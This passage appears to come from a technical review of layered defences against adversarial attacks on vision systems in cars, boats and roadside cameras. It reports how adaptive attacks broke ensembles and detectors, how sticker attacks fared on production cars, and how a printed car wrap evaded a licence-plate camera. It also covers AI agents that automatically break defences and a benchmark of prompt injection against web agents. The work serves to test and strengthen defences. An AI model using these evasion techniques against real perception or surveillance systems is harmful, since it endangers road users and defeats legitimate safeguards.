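PhySense, by Yu and colleagues, discussed earlier as a rival to other motion checks, compares the detector's label with four cues: the object's estimated size in three dimensions, the texture of eight small regions of its surface, its behaviour over time, and its interactions with other road users. If a patch makes the detector label a car as a person, the object is still about as long as a car, its surface looks like metal, and the vehicle behind keeps its distance.

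A conditional random field combines the cues. It scores a full set of labels for the scene, adding points when an object's size, texture and behaviour fit its label and when the labels of two interacting objects fit each other. It learns from data how much weight to give each behaviour and interaction for each kind of object. PhySense looks for the set of labels with the highest score. If its label for an object differs from the detector's, it raises an alarm and suggests its own label as a correction.

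In tests on two datasets of driving videos and one of simulated driving videos, PhySense detected at least 99.6% of misclassified objects and corrected at least 98%. It wrongly flagged about 5% of correctly classified objects in two of the datasets and none in the third. The reported miss rate of over 5% on nuScenes, one of the three datasets, seems inconsistent with the detection rate of at least 99.6%. When the designers of a competing system tested PhySense on nuScenes, it corrected 86.5% of misclassified objects.

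Yu and colleagues also removed one cue at a time and retrained the system.

| Cue removed | Misclassified objects corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

All four cues helped, and even the least useful, interactions, cut the share of uncorrected errors from 11.4% to 1.7%. This is good evidence that the cues complement one another against attacks that were not designed to evade the defence. The ablation does not include false-alarm rates, so it cannot show whether a cue also added false alarms on clean objects.

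Size was the most valuable cue, but PhySense uses another neural network to estimate it from the same camera image. An attacker can try to fool that network too.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense against adaptive attacks. Parts of PhySense have no gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which tries many patterns, keeps the best and recombines them. Of the examples aimed at the texture and behaviour cues, 12% got past PhySense at least once, compared with 7% of those aimed at its final output. They also tried, without success, to exploit a shortcut by which PhySense carries over labels that matched in earlier frames. They expect the attack on the final output to do better with unlimited time and queries. An attacker could also substitute differentiable imitations for the parts that have no gradient, as others have done when attacking image cleaners, and that would be a harder test than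 a genetic search.

The five classes in these tests were bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, so the tests did not measure whether PhySense could tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. In most of its errors, PhySense confused cars and trucks, which a driving system usually treats alike.

### More than one sensor

If several checks use the same camera image, an attacker's changes to that image reach all of them. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, instead used three sources of data recorded by an uncrewed boat off Plymouth: a camera, a radar, and AIS, the radio signals in which ships broadcast their identity, size and position.

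Each source has its own detector that looks for vessels. The system then checks whether other sources also show the vessel, whether the positions match, and whether the size broadcast by AIS is consistent with the radar echo. Passing a check raises the detector's confidence by a fixed amount, and failing lowers it. For example, confidence in a broadcast from an oil tanker should fall if the radar finds an object the size of a buoy.

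The table gives the mean squared error in the confidence assigned to contacts that don't exist. An error of zero means that the system assigned no confidence to any of them.

| Attack | No defence | Combined system | Best single defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels that create false contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
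| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | none |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | none |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | none |

The result for patches is the best possible, but the patch altered only the camera image. Nothing on the radar or AIS supported the false vessel, so the checks reduced confidence in it to zero. The attack would have been much harder if the test had required a matching radar echo.

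The combined system did worse than JPEG compression against altered pixels, probably because the boat's software puts the camera view and the radar and AIS displays into one picture before the data reach the detectors. An attacker who can edit that picture can draw a false contact on the radar and AIS displays at once. The sensors collect their data independently, but this attack happens after the data are joined.

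Walter and colleagues point out that compression gave less consistent results and can erase small, distant vessels. They didn't report testing the combined system with compression in front of it, although that was the obvious combination to try. In their four experiments, they also tested the three checks only as a group.

They write that more spoofed contacts help the system by giving it more to compare. But the error fell only between three contacts and five, after rising from zero with one to 0.514 with three. Perhaps a false AIS signal and a false radar echo sometimes landed close enough together to confirm each other.

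GuardAI has a smaller experiment with colour and infrared cameras on drones. Pikoulis and colleagues added random noise to the images and measured a strict form of mAP. The colour detector scored 20.3%, the infrared detector 27.5%, and the two combined 28.4%, so infrared alone provides nearly all of the improvement over colour. Combining the two also lowered precision, the share of reported objects that are real, from 66% to 52%. Random noise isn't an attack, and when the researchers optimised a patch against both cameras, it suppressed the combined detector too.

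### Plans for larger stacks

*UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024) connects attack detection, cleaning and the recognition of new classes in a loop. The system stores typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and measures how similar a new image is to the nearest one. If the similarity is unusually low, the image may be adversarial or show something new, so an autoencoder cleans it and the system measures again. If the cleaned image now matches a known class, the system reports an attack and gives that label. If it still matches nothing, the system creates a prototype for a new class.

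The second measurement sensibly uses one component to interpret another, but an attacker can exploit this. If the autoencoder can't undo an attack, the system will treat the attacked image as a new kind of object and store it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on clean images and on images altered by the one-step attack, so it may be less able to undo other kinds of attack.

GuardAI plans a larger combination of defences. A diffusion model would first clean the image. Colour and infrared detectors would then run in parallel, along with a check that object detection and segmentation agree. Further checks would run when three-dimensional data are available. A separate "defence recommender" would choose which defences to switch on for a given threat and computing budget.

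The project's January 2026 report concludes that dependable operation requires several layers of defence, not a single technique. The next steps for the project, which runs until September 2027, include testing against adaptive attackers and validating complete pipelines that combine cleaning, consistency checks, uncertainty estimates and anomaly detection. The recommendation is therefore based on tests of separate components and on general engineering judgement.

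None of ADAV, Multi-Shield, PhySense and UNICAD has all four components (an explanation check, an uncertainty estimate, a robust model and a temporal check), so none can provide an ablation of the full stack. Such an ablation would take a lot of work, because four components can be switched on in 15 combinations and each combination needs an attack designed for it. Reusing one attack for all 15 would be a static test for most of them.

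### How one layer can undo another

Each layer changes what later layers receive. A cleaner that removes half of the attacker's changes may erase the odd texture that a later uncertainty or saliency check would have detected, without restoring the correct label. GuardAI's plan carries this risk because it puts the cleaner first. UNICAD measures similarity on the original image and cleans only images that look suspicious. This preserves the signs of an attack for the similarity check, but any attack that passes the check is never cleaned.

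A cleaner can also create false signals. When Yu and colleagues compared PhySense with DiffPure, a diffusion cleaner, DiffPure added repeated patterns to images, such as several extra wheels on one vehicle. It changed the labels of 98.2% of the attacked images, but only about a quarter of the new labels were correct. The cleaner was trained on images 256 pixels wide, while the detector takes images 416 pixels wide, so a matched cleaner would probably do better. Still, diffusion cleaners add fresh random noise to every image. If the extra wheels come and go between frames, a temporal check will raise alarms on clean video. Using the same noise for neighbouring frames would help, but fixed noise is easier to attack.

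ADAV's masking could cause similar errors in its own later checks. After masking a suspicious region, ADAV stores the new output as a clean reference. If the mask covers a real car, the car is missing from that reference. If the detector still misses the car half a second later, that frame will look consistent with the reference.

Robust models are also sensitive to changes elsewhere in the system, as the earlier tests with an image compressor in front of them showed. Savva and colleagues cite studies in which adversarial training lost much of its effect when engineers stored the model's parameters as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, a common way to fit a network onto a small device. A designer should therefore measure robust accuracy on the compressed model that will run in the car.

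These conflicts won't show up when each component is tested separately. A simple first test is to record how often each check raises an alarm, on clean and on attacked images, with the other layers on and then off. If a check catches fewer attacks when the cleaner is running, and the cleaner doesn't correct the images that the check now misses, the two interfere.

### Running time

At 30 frames a second, the car has about 33 milliseconds to do all its processing for each frame. The published speeds come from different graphics cards, so they give only a rough idea of which defences would fit in that time.

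| Defence | Graphics card | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| ADAV, clean video | Nvidia T4 | 2 ms |
| Smoothing areas of sharp detail | Nvidia T4 | 13 ms |
| ADAV, attacked video | Nvidia T4 | 34 ms |
| PhySense | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 37 ms |

Multi-Shield adds a pass through CLIP for every image. C-EDL, as noted earlier, takes more than four times as long as plain evidential learning.

The first version of PhySense needed about 70 milliseconds, half of it for texture. Yu and colleagues reduced this by running independent parts in parallel. They also arranged the work as a pipeline, in which one stage starts on a new frame while the next stage finishes the previous one. A pipeline lets a system keep up with the camera even if each frame takes longer than 33 milliseconds in total. The answers arrive late, but a vehicle at 50 km/h travels only half a metre in 37 milliseconds. In a simulator,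 a vehicle with PhySense stayed within about 3 centimetres, on average, of the path it took without the system. A pipeline needs enough hardware to run all its stages at once, and every added layer makes that harder.

Diffusion cleaners are much further from fitting. Savva and colleagues made one up to 60 times faster and over 85% smaller by taking larger denoising steps and training a smaller network to imitate the original. With the same speed-up, the ImageNet cleaner described earlier would still take 0.6 seconds per image, down from 36. Savva and colleagues also report that the faster version raised robust accuracy from 55.7% to 74.3%. Their attack used approximate gradients, which can greatly overstate a cleaner's robustness, so the speed-up is better established than the gain in robustness.

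An average speed can hide how slowly a defence runs under attack. ADAV easily keeps up with clean video but slows to 20 frames a second when a patch is in view. Even if it masks the patch successfully, the car loses a third of its frames when it most needs them.

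## Combined systems tested by attackers who know the whole design

Attackers who know the whole design have beaten nearly every combined defence they have tested. Combining defences usually made the attack harder, but seldom hard enough to stop an attacker with an ordinary perturbation budget.

### One objective for every part

An adaptive attack on a stack searches for one image that meets all of these conditions at once:

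f(x′) ≠ y, and sᵢ(x′) < tᵢ for every check i, with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here sᵢ is the alarm score of check i, and tᵢ is its alarm threshold. To follow a gradient, the attacker has to combine these conditions into a single number, and a poor choice can make a weak stack look strong. Suppose two checks each raise an alarm at 0.5. One image scores 0.1 and 0.8, and another scores 0.48 on both. Minimising the sum of the scores selects the first image (0.90 against 0.96), which the second check catches. Minimising the higher score selects the second image, which passes both checks.

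Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Many of the published tests they examined used inconsistent objectives, so even a perfect search could have failed. They noticed a related problem in the test of a speech recognition defence that transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The designers had attacked both transcripts together, but they used a single setting to control the weight of both goals. Their attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change, which clearly indicates a faulty test because an unlimited change could have drowned out the recording altogether.

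### The first systematic test

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues tested whether several weak defences could be combined into a strong one. They attacked three combinations, looking for the smallest change to an image that would defeat each. They measured the size of the change by ℓ2 distance, with colour values from 0 to 1.

Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy in which a median filter has smoothed each pixel with its neighbours. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. The system flags an image if the label probabilities differ too much between any two versions. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy against static attacks, on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

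The specialists+1 ensemble, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines one network trained on every label with many specialists, each trained on only some. It uses twenty specialists for the ten digits. For example, one covers the digits most often confused with a 3 under attack, and another covers the rest. An attacked image should make the networks disagree, and the system can then reject it.

For the third combination, He and colleagues joined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong's is a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, and Metzen's does the same using the classifier's inner layers. Feinman's estimates how typical the activations in the last hidden layer are. The combined system rejects an image if any detector flags it. He and colleagues attacked it by treating "adversarial" as an eleventh label and searching for images that received a wrong label from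 the original ten.

All three combinations failed. In the squeezing and specialist tests, the attack succeeded on every image.

| Combination | Images | Compared with | Average change needed, comparison | Average change needed, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | Colour reduction alone | 0.945 | 0.601 |
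| Specialists+1 | Digits | One ordinary classifier | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | Undefended classifier | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Only the feature squeezing result on digits fairly measures what stacking added, because it compares the combination with its stronger part. Attacks on the combination needed 23% more distortion than attacks on that part alone. The specialists' 81% and the detectors' roughly 60% are gains over no defence, so they include whatever the best single part would have achieved. The specialists' figure may also be inflated because the attack on them had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, while the ordinary classifier's figure seems to come from attacks that could produce any wrong label, which is easier.

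The anomaly in the second row comes from the search method. In theory, a stack of checks is at least as hard to beat as its strongest part, yet the row shows a smaller change beating the whole system (0.601) than beating colour reduction alone (0.945). Reducing the colours removes the gradient, so He and colleagues ran the optimiser on the classifier without that step and checked whether any intermediate image still fooled it after colour reduction. They kept the smallest successful change from several random starts. This proves that a change of that size is enough, but a smaller one may exist. The images that beat the whole system got the same wrong label with and without squeezing, so they also beat colour reduction alone. Colour reduction alone therefore needs a change of at most 0.601 on average, and the search that returned 0.945 missed smaller changes that work. The 23% on digits is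 also a ratio of two upper bounds, so the true gain could be larger or smaller.

He and colleagues call all these changes small, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for digits. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.18 on CIFAR-10 would change each pixel value by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, while a distance of 4.76 on digits would change every pixel by about 43 steps.

They also tested how often an image made to evade one of the three detectors evaded the others.

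| Made to evade | Evades Gong | Evades Metzen | Evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector adds very little to Gong's or Metzen's, because an attack that beats either of them nearly always beats Feinman's as well. Attacks that beat Feinman's detector beat the other two only 18% to 21% of the time, and a designer who had measured only those rates would have concluded that the detectors had mostly different weaknesses. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each catch about half of the attacks built against the other, but an attack that targeted all three detectors together still beat them.

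### Ensembles that had passed adaptive tests

Designers responded to results like these by testing their own defences adaptively, with attacks tailored to each defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. That year they broke 13 defences, most of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

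Three of the 13 defences were ensembles. One, ADP, failed once the attack ran for long enough. Another, by Verma and Swami, is based on error-correcting codes. Each label has a codeword of zeros and ones, each network predicts one digit, and the system picks the label with the nearest codeword. If the code for Stop is 00000 and the code for Speed Limit 45 is 11111, the attacker must fool three of the five networks to change the answer.

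The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% with a budget of about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the paper also reported nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same flat grey, which should reduce any classifier to guessing among ten labels, with 10% accuracy. The inflated figures came from a series of unstable calculations after the networks' outputs, which spoiled the gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues removed those calculations and searched more persistently, accuracy fell below 5%.

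EMPIR takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their numbers at very low precision. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked it using the simplest objective they could think of, the average of the three networks' probabilities. This doesn't exactly match the attacker's goal, because fooling two networks is enough and the average also rewards fooling the third. They had planned to improve the objective if necessary, but their first attempt reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

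The attacks in this study were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Breaking a defence with many parts doesn't necessarily take a complicated attack, because often only one or two of the parts have any effect, and an attacker who finds them can leave the rest out of the attack's objective.

Gagné, who had helped design the specialist ensemble, later studied adaptive attacks with Philippon. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) agree that most ensembles remain vulnerable to these attacks. They report that error-correcting ensembles with a better architecture resist them more than ordinary ensembles do, and that a form of adversarial training designed for error-correcting ensembles helps further. This claim is more modest than the one Tramèr and colleagues refuted.

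### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that uses a single network. It makes copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them, and takes predictions from several of the network's layers, not just the last. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It rescales the scores so that no layer or label can dominate, then ranks each label's scores across the layers and uses one below the highest (the third-highest in the published code).

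The defence seemed promising because it was accurate on clean images, needed no adversarial training, and had survived AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that a person could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target label was "cat". Attacks on robust models often do this, so it looked like independent evidence of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack could succeed, using a unit test that retrains the classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the original found only 60%. They then strengthened the attack in stages, with a budget of 8/255.

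| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

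CrossMax, the rule for combining the predictions, had been masking the gradient. The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing it with a plain average while generating the adversarial images, then testing those images on the real system. All of the steps used existing techniques.

The attackers also made a serious mistake in the first version of their report, which put the defence's accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of from the original, so the total could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues accepted this and corrected the figures to those above.

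Fort also argued that the defence is stronger than the attacks suggest. In a preliminary test within the budget, a larger version that uses all 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the corrected 13.6%, which is for a smaller model, but still less than half of the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks fooled people. A lecture audience shown an altered image of a house mostly called it a road, as the model had. If an attack changes what a picture looks like to people, the model's new answer isn't clearly wrong. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of labels. Only some of the changes in the examples that Zhang and colleagues published are easy to interpret. To find out how often the attacks fool people, researchers would need to have people label a random sample of the successful ones.

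### Mixed defences as a game

The defender may also switch between defences at random. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, collected very different defences, including random image transformations, adversarial training and networks that imitate the spikes of biological neurons. They found that, on average, only 21.62% of the adversarial examples made for one defence fooled another, and they used game theory to work out how often the defender should choose each defence.

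Suppose the defender has two models and the attacker has one attack designed for each.

| | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model A | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Accuracy of model B | 80% | 20% | 30% |

If only the first two attacks exist, model B alone guarantees 20% accuracy, and choosing each model half the time guarantees 45%. The third column adds a joint attack, which reduces the even mixture's accuracy to 25%. The best the defender can then guarantee is about 28%, by choosing A one time in six. Most of the apparent gain from mixing depended on the attacker not having thought of the joint attack.

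Rathbun and colleagues included joint attacks and designed new ones. They also let the defender have several models vote on an image's label and refuse the image when no label won outright. They measured robustness as accuracy under the most successful attack in the study.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust single defence | 81.9% | 45% | not stated | 11% |
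| Mixture | 96.2% | 63% | 72.6% | 24.5% |
| Mixture that can refuse | 82.9% | 82.3% | 67.3% | 57.4% |

The gain without refusals, 18 points on CIFAR-10 with no loss of clean accuracy, is among the best evidence that a combination can outperform its parts against an informed attacker. The bottom row is harder to interpret because it has separate scores for clean and attacked images. Under Tramèr's rule, which combines the two, the score is between 65% and 82% on CIFAR-10 and between 25% and 57% on Tiny ImageNet, depending on how much the failures on clean and attacked images overlap. The low end for Tiny ImageNet is about the same as the score without refusals.

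The larger uncertainty is the list of attacks, because the game guarantees a result only against those in its table, and an attacker can use others. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted their joint attack to the voting rule, its success rate against a detector made of ordinary models rose by 50% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on Tiny ImageNet. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that following an average gradient can fail badly against random mixtures. The joint attack also follows a blend of the models' gradients, although it adjusts the weights as it goes.

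### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. Researchers have begun to test that claim with AI agents that write and run code. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such agents, the agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must produce altered versions of the images within a fixed budget. The best group of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in researchers' own code. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model named in the paper, broke 79% and 30%.

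Results from the first version of the benchmark explain much of the gap. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 24 exercises and 51 real implementations, and counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy. The best agent at the time broke 11 of the 51. It got only 31 to run in the required form, and could compute gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Failures to run code or compute gradients are not evidence that a defence is robust.

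Extra layers in a stack may therefore delay an automated attacker just by adding code that is awkward to run and differentiate. That protection will shrink as agents get better at programming. The 37% figure comes from models current in 2025, so it probably understates what agents can do now. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version.

Agents have since invented attack algorithms of their own. Those in *Claudini* (2026), which target language models, beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes that every defence should have to survive this kind of automated search. For images, *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) used agents to blend three known attacks and adjust the mixture to each picture. The blends transferred better to models the attacker hadn't seen.

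### Does a harder attack count as a gain?

Forcing an attacker to use 23% or 60% more distortion is still an improvement, but whether it matters depends on how close the attacker already was to the distortion limit. The three detectors raised the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, but tests on those images often allow an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the increase would make little difference to an attacker with that budget.

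An attacker can make up for a patch defence by using a larger patch. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that limits unusually strong activations inside a person detector. Against patches of the usual size, the detector's average precision was 37% without the defence and at least 53% with it. This advantage disappeared when they made the patch's sides 50% longer and adapted it to the defence. A larger patch is easier for people to notice, so the defence may still have some value where people are watching.

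### Attackers who know less

All the attacks on ensembles and detectors above assume that the attacker has the complete system, including its parameters. Few attackers at the roadside would have that access. Those without it can still use transfer or query attacks, and *VoteAlign* (2026) notes that some query attacks need only the target's predicted labels, not its confidence scores.

There is good evidence that attackers do worse when they don't know every detector in a system. *RAID* (2025) tested attacks on seven detectors of AI-generated images, allowing perturbations well above the usual 8/255. Each attack made for a single detector had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one of the others. A platform that ran all seven would probably catch an attacker who had prepared for only one, as long as its rule for combining their results didn't let the fooled detectors outvote the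 rest. Some detectors added less protection than others, because attacks transferred well between those built on CLIP.

An attacker who doesn't know the target can prepare for several possibilities at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this with a printed shirt and trousers designed to hide the wearer from person detectors. They optimised the pattern against three models together, and it also worked against defences that weren't among them. It hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96% of images and from each of nine defended detectors in more than 64%. They tested the nine defences one at a time, so the clothes could succeed far less often against all nine combined. The result does show that the nine defences, which came from four families, shared a weakness that an attacker could find without studying them all.

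Layering defences is easier to justify when the attacker must learn by querying the live system. If each attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker has a 36% chance of making 20 attempts unnoticed and almost no chance of making the several hundred that a typical query attack needs. The genetic search against PhySense, described earlier, rarely got past the complete system.

This protection depends on somebody acting on the first alarm. A platform can suspend an account, although the attacker may have others. The car cannot identify whoever put up the sticker, and that person may have practised on an identical car for months. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) applies the idea in its rules for testing AI agents that browse the web. The attacker gets at most 10 rounds of practice, and an attack counts only if the harmful action comes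 before the first alarm. The attacker also sees any explanation the defence gives, which is a sensible precaution because an attacker could use a message such as "the saliency map looks unusual" to work out which layer to target next.

### What a sound test has to report

A test of a combined system should report the robust accuracy of the whole system and of each part alone, with the same budget and the same effort put into each attack. The gain from combining is the difference in robust accuracy between the whole system and its best part. Most designers instead compare the whole system with an undefended model, which counts what the best part achieves alone as a gain from combining. The clean accuracy and false-alarm rate should be measured at the same thresholds as the attack results.

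The report also needs evidence that the attack works. *Learning to Verify* (2026) asks testers to attack each detector directly, check that the changes stay within the limit, and report how often the attack fools the classifier, so that readers don't credit the detector with the failures of a weak attack. Several quick checks help. With no limit on the size of the changes, the attack should always succeed. Adding more steps or restarts shouldn't change the result much, and an attack without gradients shouldn't do better than one with them. The unit test used on Ensemble Everything Everywhere checks the attack against a known answer.

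After their mistake with the budget, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues began saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program, which measures each image's distance from the original and runs the unmodified defence on it. This check would also catch a tester who attacked a simplified copy of the system and forgot to return to the real one.

Attacks on complicated systems are slow, which limits how many images can be tested. The final figures for Ensemble Everything Everywhere come from 100 images, so the true value behind the 11% could be anywhere from 5% to 17%. That is precise enough to refute a claim of 62%, but showing that a combined system beats its best component by four points would require testing on thousands of images, or at least testing both on the same images.

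The test report should state what the attacker knew, how many queries the attack used, and how many alarms it set off before it succeeded. It should also include results from a separate attack that tries to cause refusals, since combining defences gives such an attacker more alarms to trigger.

Even when attackers know the whole design, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses a program to choose which existing attacks to combine and how long to run each. Without being adapted to any particular defence, the resulting combination reduced accuracy further than the best previously known attack on 29 of 45 leading defences from RobustBench. Designers who publish their code and trained models let others run such tests.

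## Physical trials, deployed cameras and human operators

A test on a production car or an installed camera covers the whole product, including parts that laboratory tests often leave out, such as the manufacturer's image processing, the alarm thresholds and how the software uses a reading. But outsiders rarely know which defences the product contains. When an attack fails, they can't tell whether a defence stopped it or the attack didn't suit that model, and they can't switch off a component to see what it contributed. In the physical trials of PercepGuard, its designers knew exactly which defence was running, but they were testing a research prototype rather than a finished product.

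### Sticker attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system for reading road signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on production cars in general. They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading US brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both.

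The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including one by Eykholt's group. They made each pattern using two freely available detectors, without access to the cars' software. They then drove each car past each altered sign three times. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, both stop sign attacks on the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when transferring these attacks to other models. The overall rate is more reliable than the results for individual combinations, which had only three runs each. An attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight.

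Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems high, because the estimate includes every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

Attacks on commercial vision-language models have worked much better. Zhang and colleagues made hundreds of attempts to get six such models to misidentify people or accept banned images, and measured success rates of 22% to 100%. They could submit exactly the pixels they had computed, which avoided the obstacles to using a printed pattern.

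### How a car's memory changes the attack

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars stored signs they had detected. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where the sign had been. The three cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

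This amounts to an unplanned test of using several frames as a defence. The manufacturers probably added the memory to show drivers the right sign at the right moment, and the attacks' designers did not account for it. The memory accepts one brief detection and ignores later failures to detect the sign, whereas AdvIT and PercepGuard check for inconsistencies.

To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to succeed in every period long enough for the car to store it. To fake a sign, the attacker needs to succeed in only one. If hᵢ and aᵢ are the chances of hiding and faking a sign in period i, then over m periods

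chance of hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

chance of faking = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

Over five periods, an attack with an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each period has a 33% chance of hiding it in all five. An attack with a 20% chance of faking a sign in each period has a 67% chance of getting the fake sign stored.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to success rates they measured outdoors with printed stop signs. The attacks in this table had full access to the detector.

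| Hiding attack | Average over all distances | Calculated with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao's group | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia's group | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Zhao's group had also designed an attack that fakes a sign. On average, it succeeded about a third as often as their hiding attack, but with memory its success rate rose to 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding attack's 45.1%.

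The formulas assume that success in one period is independent of success in the next. On a real approach, the same lighting and print affect every period, so a hiding attack would probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

The slow test speed may also have made the cars look more resistant to hiding attacks than they would be on a road. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park they used, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take under four. If the car needs one second to store a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any given second has about a 10% chance of hiding it for the whole 50 metres at 5 mph, and about a 68% chance at 30 mph.

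It is also unclear how much the memory contributed to the cars' resistance. Wang and colleagues call it a potential major factor, but the one car without it resisted all six attacks on the stop sign, and the only car fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the detectors used to make the patterns may explain more of the resistance.

Because of the memory, a defence must be more reliable against fake signs than against attacks that hide real ones. Suppose an attack would otherwise always succeed, and an image cleaner defeats it in 30% of periods. Over five independent periods, the cleaner would defeat a hiding attack 83% of the time, because one success is enough. It would block a fake sign only 0.2% of the time, because it would have to succeed in all five periods.

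Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that make a car misread one sign as another, such as the stickers that make a Stop sign register as Speed Limit 45. They point out that the success of such an attack would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. The attacker has to fool the car while the sign is still far away if the car keeps the stored reading, but the last readings before the sign matter most if later ones replace it.

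### A patterned car and a roadside camera

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. On 7 August 2026, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen demonstrated a printed wrap meant to stop such a camera from recognising a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that, in a single test, the camera recorded the wrapped Toyota Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car. A person watching the video would still see a car, as Bitdefender points out, but the software would not log the plate or send an alert.

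Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* (2026) gives a fuller account of tests with a wrapped Yaris, and the results are less impressive. The camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped car was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, it saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the bodywork was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. It failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well.

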